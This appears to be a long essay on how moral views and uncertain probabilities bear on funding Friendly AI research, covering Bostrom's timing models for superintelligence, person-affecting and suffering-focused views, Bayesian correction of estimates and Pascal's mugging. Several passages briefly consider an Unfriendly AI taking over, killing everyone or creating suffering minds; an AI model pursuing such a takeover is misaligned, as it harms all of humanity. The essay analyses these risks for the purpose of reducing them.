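Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A person who rejects it may wonder why their intuitions should count as evidence of anything. Muehlhauser answered this in a footnote to his 2013 post for MIRI. A realist can treat intuitions as data about what is morally true, while someone who rejects realism can treat them as data about what they value, or would value if they had more time to think and resolve their contradictions. Beckstead's argument for the importance of the far future can work on either view. Muehlhauser accepted the argument even though, as he said, most philosophers would not call him a moral realist.

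The two readings have different implications when thoughtful people disagree. Yudkowsky and Dai both noticed that their feelings did not scale with the number of people affected. Yudkowsky came to care more about humanity, while Dai came to care less about strangers. If the realist reading is right, at least one of them has probably made a mistake. On the other reading, each may have correctly discovered his own values, and the importance of Friendly AI may differ from person to person.

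We then need to know what kind of thinking reveals a person's values. If someone changes their mind after being reminded that extinction would prevent future lives, that is good evidence of what they care about, because the reminder adds a relevant fact. A vivid description of one suffering child may change their mind just as much without telling them anything new. Advocates of Friendly AI cannot consistently dismiss this kind of influence while relying on moving descriptions of a future among the stars.

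### From caring to choosing a solution

In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a reader asked Karnofsky whether anyone who values total well-being must prefer even a slight reduction in existential risk to the best charity for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with this if taken literally, but said that he was not a strict utilitarian and that people jumped too quickly from that claim to the conclusion that existential risk charities were the best to support. He saw "an enormous gulf" between the two because none of the projects he had discussed had convinced him that it would noticeably improve humanity's chances.

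Karnofsky said that he valued future generations, and that cutting the chance of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of investment. He would even pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths, if he had high confidence in the figures. This is the kind of multiplication Yudkowsky recommends. Karnofsky objected that nobody had given him figures he could trust.

He was also bothered that the arguments seemed "non-contingent", meaning they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the staff. If an argument for a charity would be just as strong after all its researchers had resigned, it gives no information about whether the charity works. He put more trust in projects with visible results in the short or medium term, partly because those results can show that a project is failing.

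Beckstead replied that people who cannot give an exact probability may still be confident that it is above some low threshold. Karnofsky answered that he could not put the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any particular threshold. How to act on chances like that is a further problem, one about evidence, and caring more would not help with it.

Caring more about the future can change whether a donor should choose Friendly AI research over malaria prevention, but it doesn't change which way of improving the future is most effective. To use invented figures, suppose one donor thinks a good future is worth 10 billion lives and another thinks it is worth a million times as many. A grant to Friendly AI research would raise the chance of that future by one in 100 million, and the same money would save 500 people from malaria. The first donor values the research at 100 lives and should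 give to malaria prevention, while the second values it at 100 million and should give to research. If the same money could instead fund a campaign to halt AI that raised the chance by three in 100 million, both donors should prefer the campaign to the research, because it would raise the chance of the same future three times as much.

People can therefore use how much they care to settle whether the long-term future deserves their money, but not whether to secure it by building Friendly AI, halting AI or doing something else. If the research in this example lowered the chance of a good future, as Karnofsky feared the Singularity Institute's work might, the second donor would have a million times as much reason as the first to stop it.

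## Seeing how the ranking shifts with whose lives count

Donors who want the same future should rank the solutions alike, but people who disagree about whose lives count want different futures, so they can favor different solutions even when they agree on the facts. One may want to wait forty years so that superintelligence is safe, while another wants somebody to build it today.

On the impersonal view, possible future people count, so it is a loss if they never exist. On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of existing people counts. Both views favour deflecting an asteroid due next week. They differ on superintelligence because delaying it can make the future safer for people who do not exist yet, but many existing people will die during the delay.

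### Why the impersonal view puts safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that ten billion people could live around each, or 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

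By this reckoning, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. But people can change the date of settlement only by years or decades, and galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

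This is why the timing rule for superintelligence included background risk as the only downside of waiting. A year's delay loses a billionth of a billion-year future, and the expected loss from a background risk of 0.2% a year is two million times as large.

The argument assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or how many other people exist. Bostrom thinks both assumptions can be relaxed somewhat, but a reader who gives very little weight to lives in distant centuries will not reach his conclusion.

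Beckstead amends this argument by proposing to look for trajectory changes of every kind, not just ways to prevent extinction. Bostrom had shown that lasting effects outweigh speed, but not that preventing extinction is the best lasting effect to work on. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else soon would have, so he mostly brought the date forward. The American constitution, by contrast, would have been different if other men had written it, and it is now hard to change. Small lasting improvements can be worth as much as raising the chance of survival. If humanity has a 70% chance of surviving, making every surviving future 1% better is worth as much as raising that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

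Bostrom replied that the worst lasting changes already count as existential catastrophes. He agreed that the concept is most useful if the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and mentioned the idea that good civilisations might all eventually approach the best course. If they do, small early differences will disappear, and survival is nearly all that matters. Otherwise, better institutions and moral norms become serious rivals to Friendly AI, and the content of Friendliness matters more, because a superintelligence's first goals could last much longer than any constitution.

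### Why existing people might want superintelligence sooner

Bostrom recognised in 2003 that a person-affecting view would give speed more weight. If nobody alive today will see the galaxies settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person now living, a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. But new technology might give some of them extremely long lives. They could lose that chance either by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrives.

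In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares these dangers. He likens developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. Not developing it is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

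His first calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence with good goals could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live for another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

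(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread, because it compares building now only with never building. Bostrom's next model also lets people wait for safety research. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the transition risk. Existing people gain from waiting only while the transition risk is above

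(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

With 40 years left on average, *m*₀ is 2.5%. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 32%. A transition risk of 30% is already below this, so existing people should want superintelligence immediately. With the same risk and research, the best wait on the impersonal view was 41 years, until the risk had fallen to 3.8%.

The two rules have almost the same form. A year of waiting carries a 0.2% chance of losing the future on the impersonal view, while on the person-affecting view it means losing 2.5% of the people whose future is at stake, which is more than twelve times as much. Even so, the person-affecting view does not favour building at every risk below 97%. If the risk started at 50%, existing people should wait about nine years for it to fall to 32%.

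Bostrom then discounts future years, so that each counts for 3% less than the one before, and allows for life after superintelligence to be better as well as longer. The table applies his formulas to a transition risk that starts at 30% and falls by 5% of its value each year. The last two rows change the factual assumptions rather than what people value.

| Whose lives count, and on what assumptions | Build once the risk is below | Wait |
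|---|---|---|
| All possible people, with a background risk of 0.2% a year | 3.8% | 41 years |
| Existing people, who would live 1,400 years | 32% | none |
| The same, with future years discounted at 3% | 23% | 5 years |
| The same, discounted at 3%, with life twice as good afterwards | 37% | none |
| Existing people, who would gain only 20 years | 11% | 20 years |
| Existing people, who would live 1,400 years, after ordinary medicine has cut the death rate to a tenth | 3.3% | 43 years |

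Discounting can therefore favour waiting, because it makes distant centuries of extra life less attractive, or favour moving sooner, because it makes people impatient for a much better life. Improving the quality of life further has a limited effect, because even an infinitely good outcome does not justify passing up an easy way to make it more likely.

In the last row, medicine without superintelligence makes people ten times less likely to die each year. Existing people would then want to wait slightly longer than the impersonal view recommends. The two views conflict largely because people currently die so soon.

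Existing people's interests also differ. By the same formula, somebody with 10 years left should accept a transition risk of up to 66%, while somebody with 60 years left should wait about five years for a 30% risk to fall to 23%. Bostrom adds that poor, sick and unhappy people have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier date.

Bostrom also asks when a pause would do the most good. Researchers can learn more once they have the actual system to study, so he assumes that risk then falls unusually fast, at 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. In one example, the system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. People should then build it as fast as they can and wait 1.3 years before releasing it fully, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

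The plan assumes a burst of safety progress and depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. A pause of 1.3 years is longer than the lead Amodei thinks American companies have over Chinese ones, so it would probably need an international agreement. Without one, rushing to the point where the pause should start could leave nobody able to slow down.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He leaves out the impersonal view and stranger considerations such as digital minds and alien civilisations. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work into secret military programmes or turning into a permanent ban.

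### The dispute over Bostrom's argument

Readers of the Less Wrong post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised many of the objections, and Bostrom answered several of them there. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that besides healthy years for themselves, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel. He left the wish for humanity's survival to a separate analysis.

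That wish is the most important omission. Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, said that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. That reaction is hard to explain on a purely person-affecting view. Habryka also argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and often leave their successors in debt. Habryka replied convincingly that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

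A little concern for future generations can delay the best launch date by years. One reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People who waited that long could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to 6%.

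One calculation can also combine the two views. Suppose a secure long-term future for humanity counts as much as giving every existing person 1,400 years. With the 30% transition risk and 0.2% background risk used above, the best wait is about nine years. If the long-term future counts ten times as much, the best wait is about 33 years. Combining them fits Bostrom's description of the person-affecting view as one of several moral theories in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which the theories share influence. He told readers he would not endorse that view as the whole truth.

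In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this defence too easy. He accuses Bostrom of making a striking case for haste while preparing to answer objections to its recklessness by saying that the paper only explores one moral view. Kulveit made the same complaint, and Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper that way. Misusing a conditional argument doesn't make it invalid. But Bostrom is partly to blame for careless readings, because he states some of his conclusions without the condition, including his claim that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

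Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and here the patients are everyone on Earth. Häggström thinks requiring unanimity would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree first. He doubts that many would risk dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. In the Less Wrong discussion, Bostrom had said that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand. If most people would refuse the gamble, a company isn't entitled to take it for them on the basis of a life expectancy calculation.

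Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone then scores the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to think the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. His reply makes clear that he doesn't endorse the mass killing, but the comparison still shows how much the model leaves out by counting only the years that existing people live.

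The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, average life expectancy across 8 billion people would rise by less than five hours, and virtually no risk of extinction would be worth taking. Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense would presumably share the benefits widely, but a machine that served its owners might not.

Bostrom models a fall in the death rate, which could add decades to the best wait, but some readers asked why he had not estimated the chance that medicine would extend lives without superintelligence. Others suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer, but he thought that very few people would sign up for cryonics and that longevity research had so far been slow. He also pointed out that a nuclear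 war or a pandemic would threaten existing people even if humanity eventually recovered, so delay is more dangerous for them than the background risk of extinction suggests.

### Views that put suffering first

Bostrom's models treat death as the worst thing that can happen. One reader thought a near miss could easily be worse, especially if powerful people made a superintelligence obey them and used it to dominate everyone else forever. For people with suffering-focused views, who think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, such outcomes carry the most weight in the calculation.

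These people count the suffering of future people fully but, unlike Bostrom in 2003, see little or no loss if happy people never come into existence. If happiness and suffering count equally, a future in which 99 of every 100 people are happy and one is as miserable as each of the others is happy is very good. But to someone who gives suffering more than 99 times as much weight as happiness, that future is worse than an empty universe.

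Preventing extinction therefore ranks lower on such a view. Suppose an engineered disease has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and humanity, if it survives, has a 2% chance of spreading vast suffering through space. Preventing the disease raises the overall chance of vast suffering by 0.02 percentage points. A project that lowers the 2% to 1.9% reduces the overall chance by about 0.1 points. Someone who wants a large and happy future would probably prevent the disease, while someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering would choose the second project.

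These views don't justify causing a catastrophe. It would immediately cause terrible suffering, and if it fell short of extinction, the survivors might rebuild a crueller civilisation. People who hold these views also share the world with many who want humanity to flourish, and both sides can gain by working together to make good futures less likely to contain misery.

Such cooperation looks most promising on AI, because an Unfriendly AI could kill everyone and then spread through space itself, whereas a disease that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the galaxy. The AI might create enormous numbers of suffering minds if they served its goals. So preventing an AI takeover both lets a risky human civilisation continue and changes who, or what, controls the resources of space.

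Whether Friendly AI research reduces the risk of vast suffering then depends on how often it produces near misses rather than Friendly AI. Suppose the chance of vast suffering is 5% under an Unfriendly AI, 1% under a Friendly one and 20% after a near miss (invented figures). A research programme that turns ten percentage points of Unfriendly outcomes into Friendly ones lowers the overall chance of vast suffering by 0.4 points. If it also turns three points of Unfriendly outcomes into near misses, that adds 0.45 points, for a net increase of 0.05 points.

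People who hold this view should therefore favour research that makes failures less terrible, and safeguards against cruel or dictatorial uses of AI. They also have good reason to support a halt for as long as it can last. One suffering-focused reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* agreed with Bostrom that civilisation was in poor shape, but thought this made launching a superintelligence even less appealing.

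### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

Someone can value happy future lives as much as Bostrom did in 2003 and still doubt that survival deserves most of the effort. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that improving the futures in which humanity survives is in the same range of importance as ensuring its survival.

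The argument uses a simple model from *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a paper from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. Let *S* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Let *F* be the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the best future it could achieve. The expected value of the future is then roughly *S* × *F*.

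*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes an example in which *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

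The result depends heavily on *F*. Perfect safety adds *F*(1 − *S*) and perfect flourishing adds *S*(1 − *F*), so flourishing is the larger problem whenever *F*, the value of surviving futures as a share of the best, is lower than *S*, the chance of surviving. If *F* were 90% in the example, perfect safety would add 18 points and perfect flourishing only 8. If Bostrom's reply to Beckstead is right that good civilisations tend to approach the best course by themselves, *F* is high and survival should come first.

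MacAskill thinks *F* is low and that far fewer people work on flourishing than on survival, but he also thinks flourishing is probably less tractable. According to the summary, he calls this the strongest argument against his view. In the example, to match survival work, flourishing work needs to close only a thirty-sixth as large a share of its gap with the same money. Even that may be hard, because a donor may have no idea which actions would improve a civilisation centuries from now, and some attempts would make it worse.

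For Friendly AI, the argument raises the value of goalcraft relative to aimability. Obedient machines could raise *S* by preventing an AI takeover, but the people in charge might use them to preserve mediocre values forever, keeping *F* low. MacAskill's view therefore favours work on who controls superintelligence and on keeping later generations free to correct mistakes. He does not recommend steering towards one narrow picture of the ideal future, which might repeat the error of the ancient Greeks in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's example.

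### Which solution each view favours

The table keeps to the facts used above, including a 30% transition risk that research can reduce by 5% of its value each year.

| What matters | Solution favoured | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All possible lives, with futures either very good or nearly worthless | Friendly AI after decades of safety work, protected by a halt if governments can enforce one | A much higher background risk, or research that makes no progress |
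| All possible lives, with surviving futures that vary widely in value | Friendly AI with carefully chosen goals, together with better institutions | Evidence that good civilisations improve by themselves, or that nobody can steer them |
| Existing people, who could live for centuries | Friendly AI as soon as possible, with a short pause before full release if the system's makers can learn quickly from it | Medicine that extends life without superintelligence, or treatment for only a few |
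| Existing people, who could gain only a few decades | About twenty more years of safety work, alongside ordinary health programmes | A realistic prospect of much longer lives |
| Existing people, who also care whether humanity continues | Friendly AI after a wait of years or decades, depending on how much they care | A change in the weight they give to future generations |
| Mainly the prevention of suffering | A halt while it lasts, and AI safety work aimed at the worst outcomes and at near misses | Evidence that safety research makes near misses more likely |

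## Deciding when the probabilities are guesses

These waits and rankings depend on unmeasured figures, such as a transition risk of 30% that falls by a twentieth each year. We can estimate the risk from asteroids fairly precisely from past impacts. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that we can't estimate the risk from AI this way, because its history contains no catastrophe and so is consistent with a very wide range of risks. People's estimates within that range depend largely on what they assumed beforehand. Kruel complained in 2010 about estimates built on other estimates, but a donor who shares that worry still has to choose who gets the money.

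### Karnofsky's case against taking estimates literally

Some donors multiply their guesses together and act on the result. Karnofsky criticised this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He had met people who thought charities that reduce extinction risk must be the best, because saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He argued that a rough calculation, even one that is as likely to be too low as too high, is not the expected value. He did not object to maximising expected value itself.

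His everyday example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, builds this caution into its scores by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

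Charities have no such reviews to count, so Karnofsky used a more general formula, which Dario Amodei worked out for him. The donor starts with a prior, meaning what they would expect of a charity before seeing the calculation. Let the prior be *m* ± *s* and the new estimate *x* ± *e*, where *s* and *e* are standard deviations. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the corrected estimate is

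(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²).

Each figure counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its uncertainty. Take a donor whose prior is 1 ± 1, in units of good done per dollar, and a calculation that puts Friendly AI research at 1,000 ± 1,000. The prior has a precision of 1 and the calculation a precision of one-millionth, so the answer is

(1 + 0.001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001.

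The donor should expect the research to be barely better than an average charity. An estimate of 10 ± 10 would have raised the answer to 1.09, so the more modest claim helps the charity more. Marking down a bold estimate to 1% of its value may feel very cautious, but here it would still leave the donor with an estimate of 10.

Choosing the highest of many estimates makes the problem worse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the top-ranked option usually turns out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because a lucky error helped put it on top. If ten projects are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the top one will look about 1.5 better than it is. With a hundred projects, the gap is about 2.5. If someone chose Friendly AI after comparing a long list of causes, some of its lead is probably luck.

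### How much the answer depends on the prior

In a reply that MIRI paid for, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas (2013) accepted that rough estimates need correcting but argued that Karnofsky's examples ruled out extraordinary charities in advance. A normal distribution has thin tails, so values far from the average are almost impossible. In the example above, a true value of 1,000 would be 999 standard deviations above the average. Even if a thousand independent calculations all gave 1,000 ± 1,000, the corrected figure would rise only to about 2.

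Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, pointed out that real charities don't fit a normal prior. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under that prior, the chance of finding a charity more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions.

A log-normal prior, in which charities differ by multiples, is more realistic. A reader of *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky's follow-up, thought the data on health programmes strongly suggested this shape. The table uses a log-normal prior in which the typical charity scores 1 and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. A few excellent charities raise the average to 14.

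| Prior | Estimate | Expected value before | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 1 ± 1 | 1,000 ± 1,000 | 1 | 1.001 |
| Log-normal | 1,000, give or take a factor of ten | 14 | 119 |
| Log-normal | 1,000, give or take a factor of 1,000 | 14 | 22 |

The correction is still large, since 1,000 shrinks to 119 at best. But a charity that does 119 units of good is more than eight times as good as average, so Karnofsky's dramatic result came mostly from the thin tail. His more general point still holds in the last row, where a very shaky estimate hardly matters.

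Kaas also tried a prior with a thicker tail, under which one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Finding one of the latter is easier than those odds suggest, because a donor can quickly dismiss most charities, which aren't attempting anything on that scale. The donor also doesn't have to find the single best one. Narrowing the million down to a hundred is enough, because a 1% chance of saving 100,000 people is worth as much as saving 1,000 for certain. Deciding whether Friendly AI research belongs among that hundred requires evidence about the research, which a prior can't provide.

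Karnofsky replied in the comments that he agreed with the title. He thought the correction defeated only existential risk charities without a strong argument that they could make a difference. He added that his prior was about how much better one action is than another, and that ordinary charity may also affect the distant future. A child saved from malaria might grow up to help the world through a crisis. If such effects are common, the advantage of Friendly AI research over bednets is smaller than a count of the lives directly at stake would suggest.

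Nobody knows the right prior. David Barry, a reader of the 2011 post, took an estimate that a deworming charity saves a life for $100 and assumed that it came from the top 5% of the range. If the middle 95% of such charities differ in effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one spends $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of ten, it spends $260. Karnofsky preferred to rely on his intuition and say so. This is honest, but it gives someone with different intuitions little reason to follow him.

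### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness justified believing in God. Yudkowsky described a finite version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if you refuse. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The threat is absurd, but anyone can name such a number in a few symbols, so the stakes can grow much faster than the story's probability shrinks. Someone who just multiplies the stakes by their probability has to pay. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, Pascal hands over his wallet.

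Karnofsky's formula removes the problem. With a prior of 0 ± 1, a claim of *X* ± *X* is worth *X*/(*X*² + 1), or slightly less than 1/*X*, so a threat to kill more people deserves less attention. Kaas thought this solution would also make people dismiss strong evidence. He imagined a coin that always lands heads if people really can affect an astronomically large future, but is otherwise fair. A fair coin lands heads forty times in a row about once in a trillion attempts, so most people who saw that would come to believe they can affect such a future, but someone whose prior was low enough to cancel out the stakes would not.

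Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of vast value override everything else. Critics have often accused supporters of Friendly AI of this, because the supporters want people to give up guaranteed benefits for a small chance of saving the world.

### Why advocates deny that Friendly AI is such a case

Yudkowsky rejects these wagers too. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he writes that people who organise their lives around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge benefit are "almost certainly doomed in practice", unless they have underestimated the chance. His example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and, when a colleague asked what he meant by "remote", said ten per cent.

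The usual defence separates the chance that the whole effort succeeds from the chance that one donor makes the difference. According to *Pascal’s Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, each extra dollar has only a tiny chance of deciding whether a large project succeeds or fails, as does each volunteer in a presidential election. Donating would be a Pascal's wager only if the entire route to safety were improbable. *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* adds that people routinely insure or protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks without being called fanatics.

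Some invented figures show when the defence works. If $10 billion of research lowered the chance that everyone dies by five percentage points, $2,000 would lower it by one in 100 million on average. That would save 80 lives, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. If the $10 billion lowered the chance by only a twentieth of a point, the same $2,000 would save 0.8 lives, slightly fewer than the one life it might save through bednets. If the research did less than that, supporters would have to appeal to people who do not exist yet, and the less it did, the more their argument would resemble the mugger's.

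Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute once estimated that research on AI risk saved eight present lives per dollar. Kaas suspected this was too high, but calculated that it would have to be about 10,000 times too high for malaria charities to do better. Readers argued over whether such a figure was a Pascal's mugging. That depends on whether the five or six guesses behind it are reasonable, not on its size, and an organisation's estimate of its own value is probably biased upwards.

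So the defence covers people who think Friendly AI has a fair chance of success, but not someone who puts that chance at one in a trillion and donates anyway because the future could hold so many lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how easily a reasonable person could come to reason this way. Its mugger wants Pascal to buy a pint in a pub, and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic.

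### Where philosophers stand on fanaticism

Few philosophers like fanaticism, but it is hard to reject. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in the probability. Each swap looks sensible. After 50,000 swaps, she dies that night holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

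She can avoid this by refusing one of the swaps, but then she turns down a vastly longer life to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas call that timidity, and they call accepting every swap recklessness. She could also say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find all three answers deeply unpalatable. They also show that people who average over competing moral theories by expected utility may have to be reckless if they give any weight at all to a reckless theory.

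Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless answer. His main argument concerns someone who prefers a sure good to a tiny chance of a huge one, and who doesn't know how much happiness and misery there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which nothing they do can change. Wilkinson proves that if this uncertainty has the right shape, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total of good in the history of the world, so they should take it. But they also know that if years of digging there settled the matter, they would prefer the sure good whatever they had found. He thinks reasoning like this is more absurd than being a fanatic.

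Others resist arguments of this kind. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, points out that the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* favours a middle position, on which a person may have no settled preference between the sure good and the long shot. According to *Summary*, Petra Kosonen argues that the far future can still matter a great deal to people who treat very small probabilities as zero.

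A donor who follows that last policy has to decide which probability to round down. If a million people could each cut the risk of extinction by one in ten million, together they would cut it by ten percentage points. If each treats their own share as zero, they lose that whole reduction. It makes more sense to apply the cut-off to the whole effort, and Friendly AI work would pass on most published estimates of AI risk. The philosophical dispute matters more to someone like Thorstad, who doubts that humanity will ever become safe.

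### Considerations that reverse a plan

A calculation can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Bostrom calls a fact or argument a "crucial consideration" if it would overturn a plan rather than adjust it. For example, a much higher background risk would be a reason to build superintelligence at once instead of waiting.

Several undiscovered considerations can make a plan almost as likely to harm as to help. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 20% chance of turning a helpful plan into an equally harmful one or the reverse. The plan stays helpful if none or exactly two of them apply, which has about a 61% chance of happening. Its expected benefit falls to about 22% of the original figure. Someone who found one such reversal last year and two the year before should probably expect more.

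Wei Dai suggested that open research on Friendly AI might help somebody build an Unfriendly AI sooner, and humanity would then lose its chance to reach safety through brain emulation or enhanced intelligence. Vladimir Nesov agreed that the research could raise the danger in any given period of years, but replied that what matters is the chance of ever building a Friendly AI. He recalled estimating a 95% chance that humanity would never build one if people did the research before emulation arrived, and a 97% chance if they did not.

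They disagreed mainly about how likely the later attempt was to succeed. Suppose that without the research, humanity has a 50% chance of reaching the age of emulation and then a 6% chance of success, which gives the 3% overall chance implied by Nesov's estimate. With the research, humanity has a 2.6% chance of succeeding straight away, but its chance of reaching emulation falls to 40%. The later attempt then adds 2.4%, for a total of 5%. With these numbers, the research is worthwhile as long as the later attempt has less than a 26% chance of succeeding. If that chance were 50%, the research would lower the overall chance from 25% to 22.6%.

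Another participant thought people should not accept a fairly predictable harm now for such a distant benefit, and wanted the research to stop until those with doubts had agreed to it. That rule would be safer if everyone obeyed it, but builders who don't care about Friendliness would carry on. Training on human judgements later made chatbots better behaved and more useful, so it probably increased demand for more powerful ones. Nobody has shown whether the training lowered the risk overall.

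### Backing the best estimate or spreading effort

The simplest policy is to adjust each estimate for how weak its evidence is, then give all the money to the option with the highest adjusted estimate. This makes sense because a dollar spent on the second-best option does less good on average. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should still give less weight to a weakly supported estimate after this adjustment. That seems to penalise the same weakness twice, unless the weakness means that the donor could soon learn more.

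Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to spread effort across approaches, though people often do so for that reason. Suppose that exactly one of two approaches can work, with a 60% chance that it is Friendly AI research and a 40% chance that it is a worldwide halt. Suppose also that putting humanity's whole budget into the right one would guarantee success. If returns are constant, putting half the budget into the right approach gives a 50% chance of success. If returns diminish, early money does more, and half the budget might give a 71% chance (the square root of one half).

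| Share to research and to a halt | Chance of success, constant returns | Chance of success, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 69% and 31% | 54% | 72% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 0% and 100% | 40% | 40% |

Spreading the money is best only in the last column, where the first money for a halt achieves much more than the last money for research. Even there, a small donor need not split a gift, because giving all of it to the neglected option improves the overall split. If other people already give 90% of the budget to research, the next dollar does twice as much good going to a halt as to research, although research would be better if all the money had to go to one option.

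### Buying information first

Expected value itself favours an inquiry that could change the decision, which counters Karnofsky's fear that people who trusted their first estimate would never pay to check it. He worried that if they thought they could control the weather, and that doing so would be enormously valuable, they would see no reason to spend money on finding out whether it worked.

Suppose a donor thinks Friendly AI research has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of backfiring and doing 10 units of harm. The research is worth 2 units on average, and a safer project is worth 1. The donor could first spend a tenth of the money on a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, then fund the research if the result is favourable and the safer project if it isn't. This plan is worth about 4 units after paying for the study, twice as much as funding the research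 immediately.

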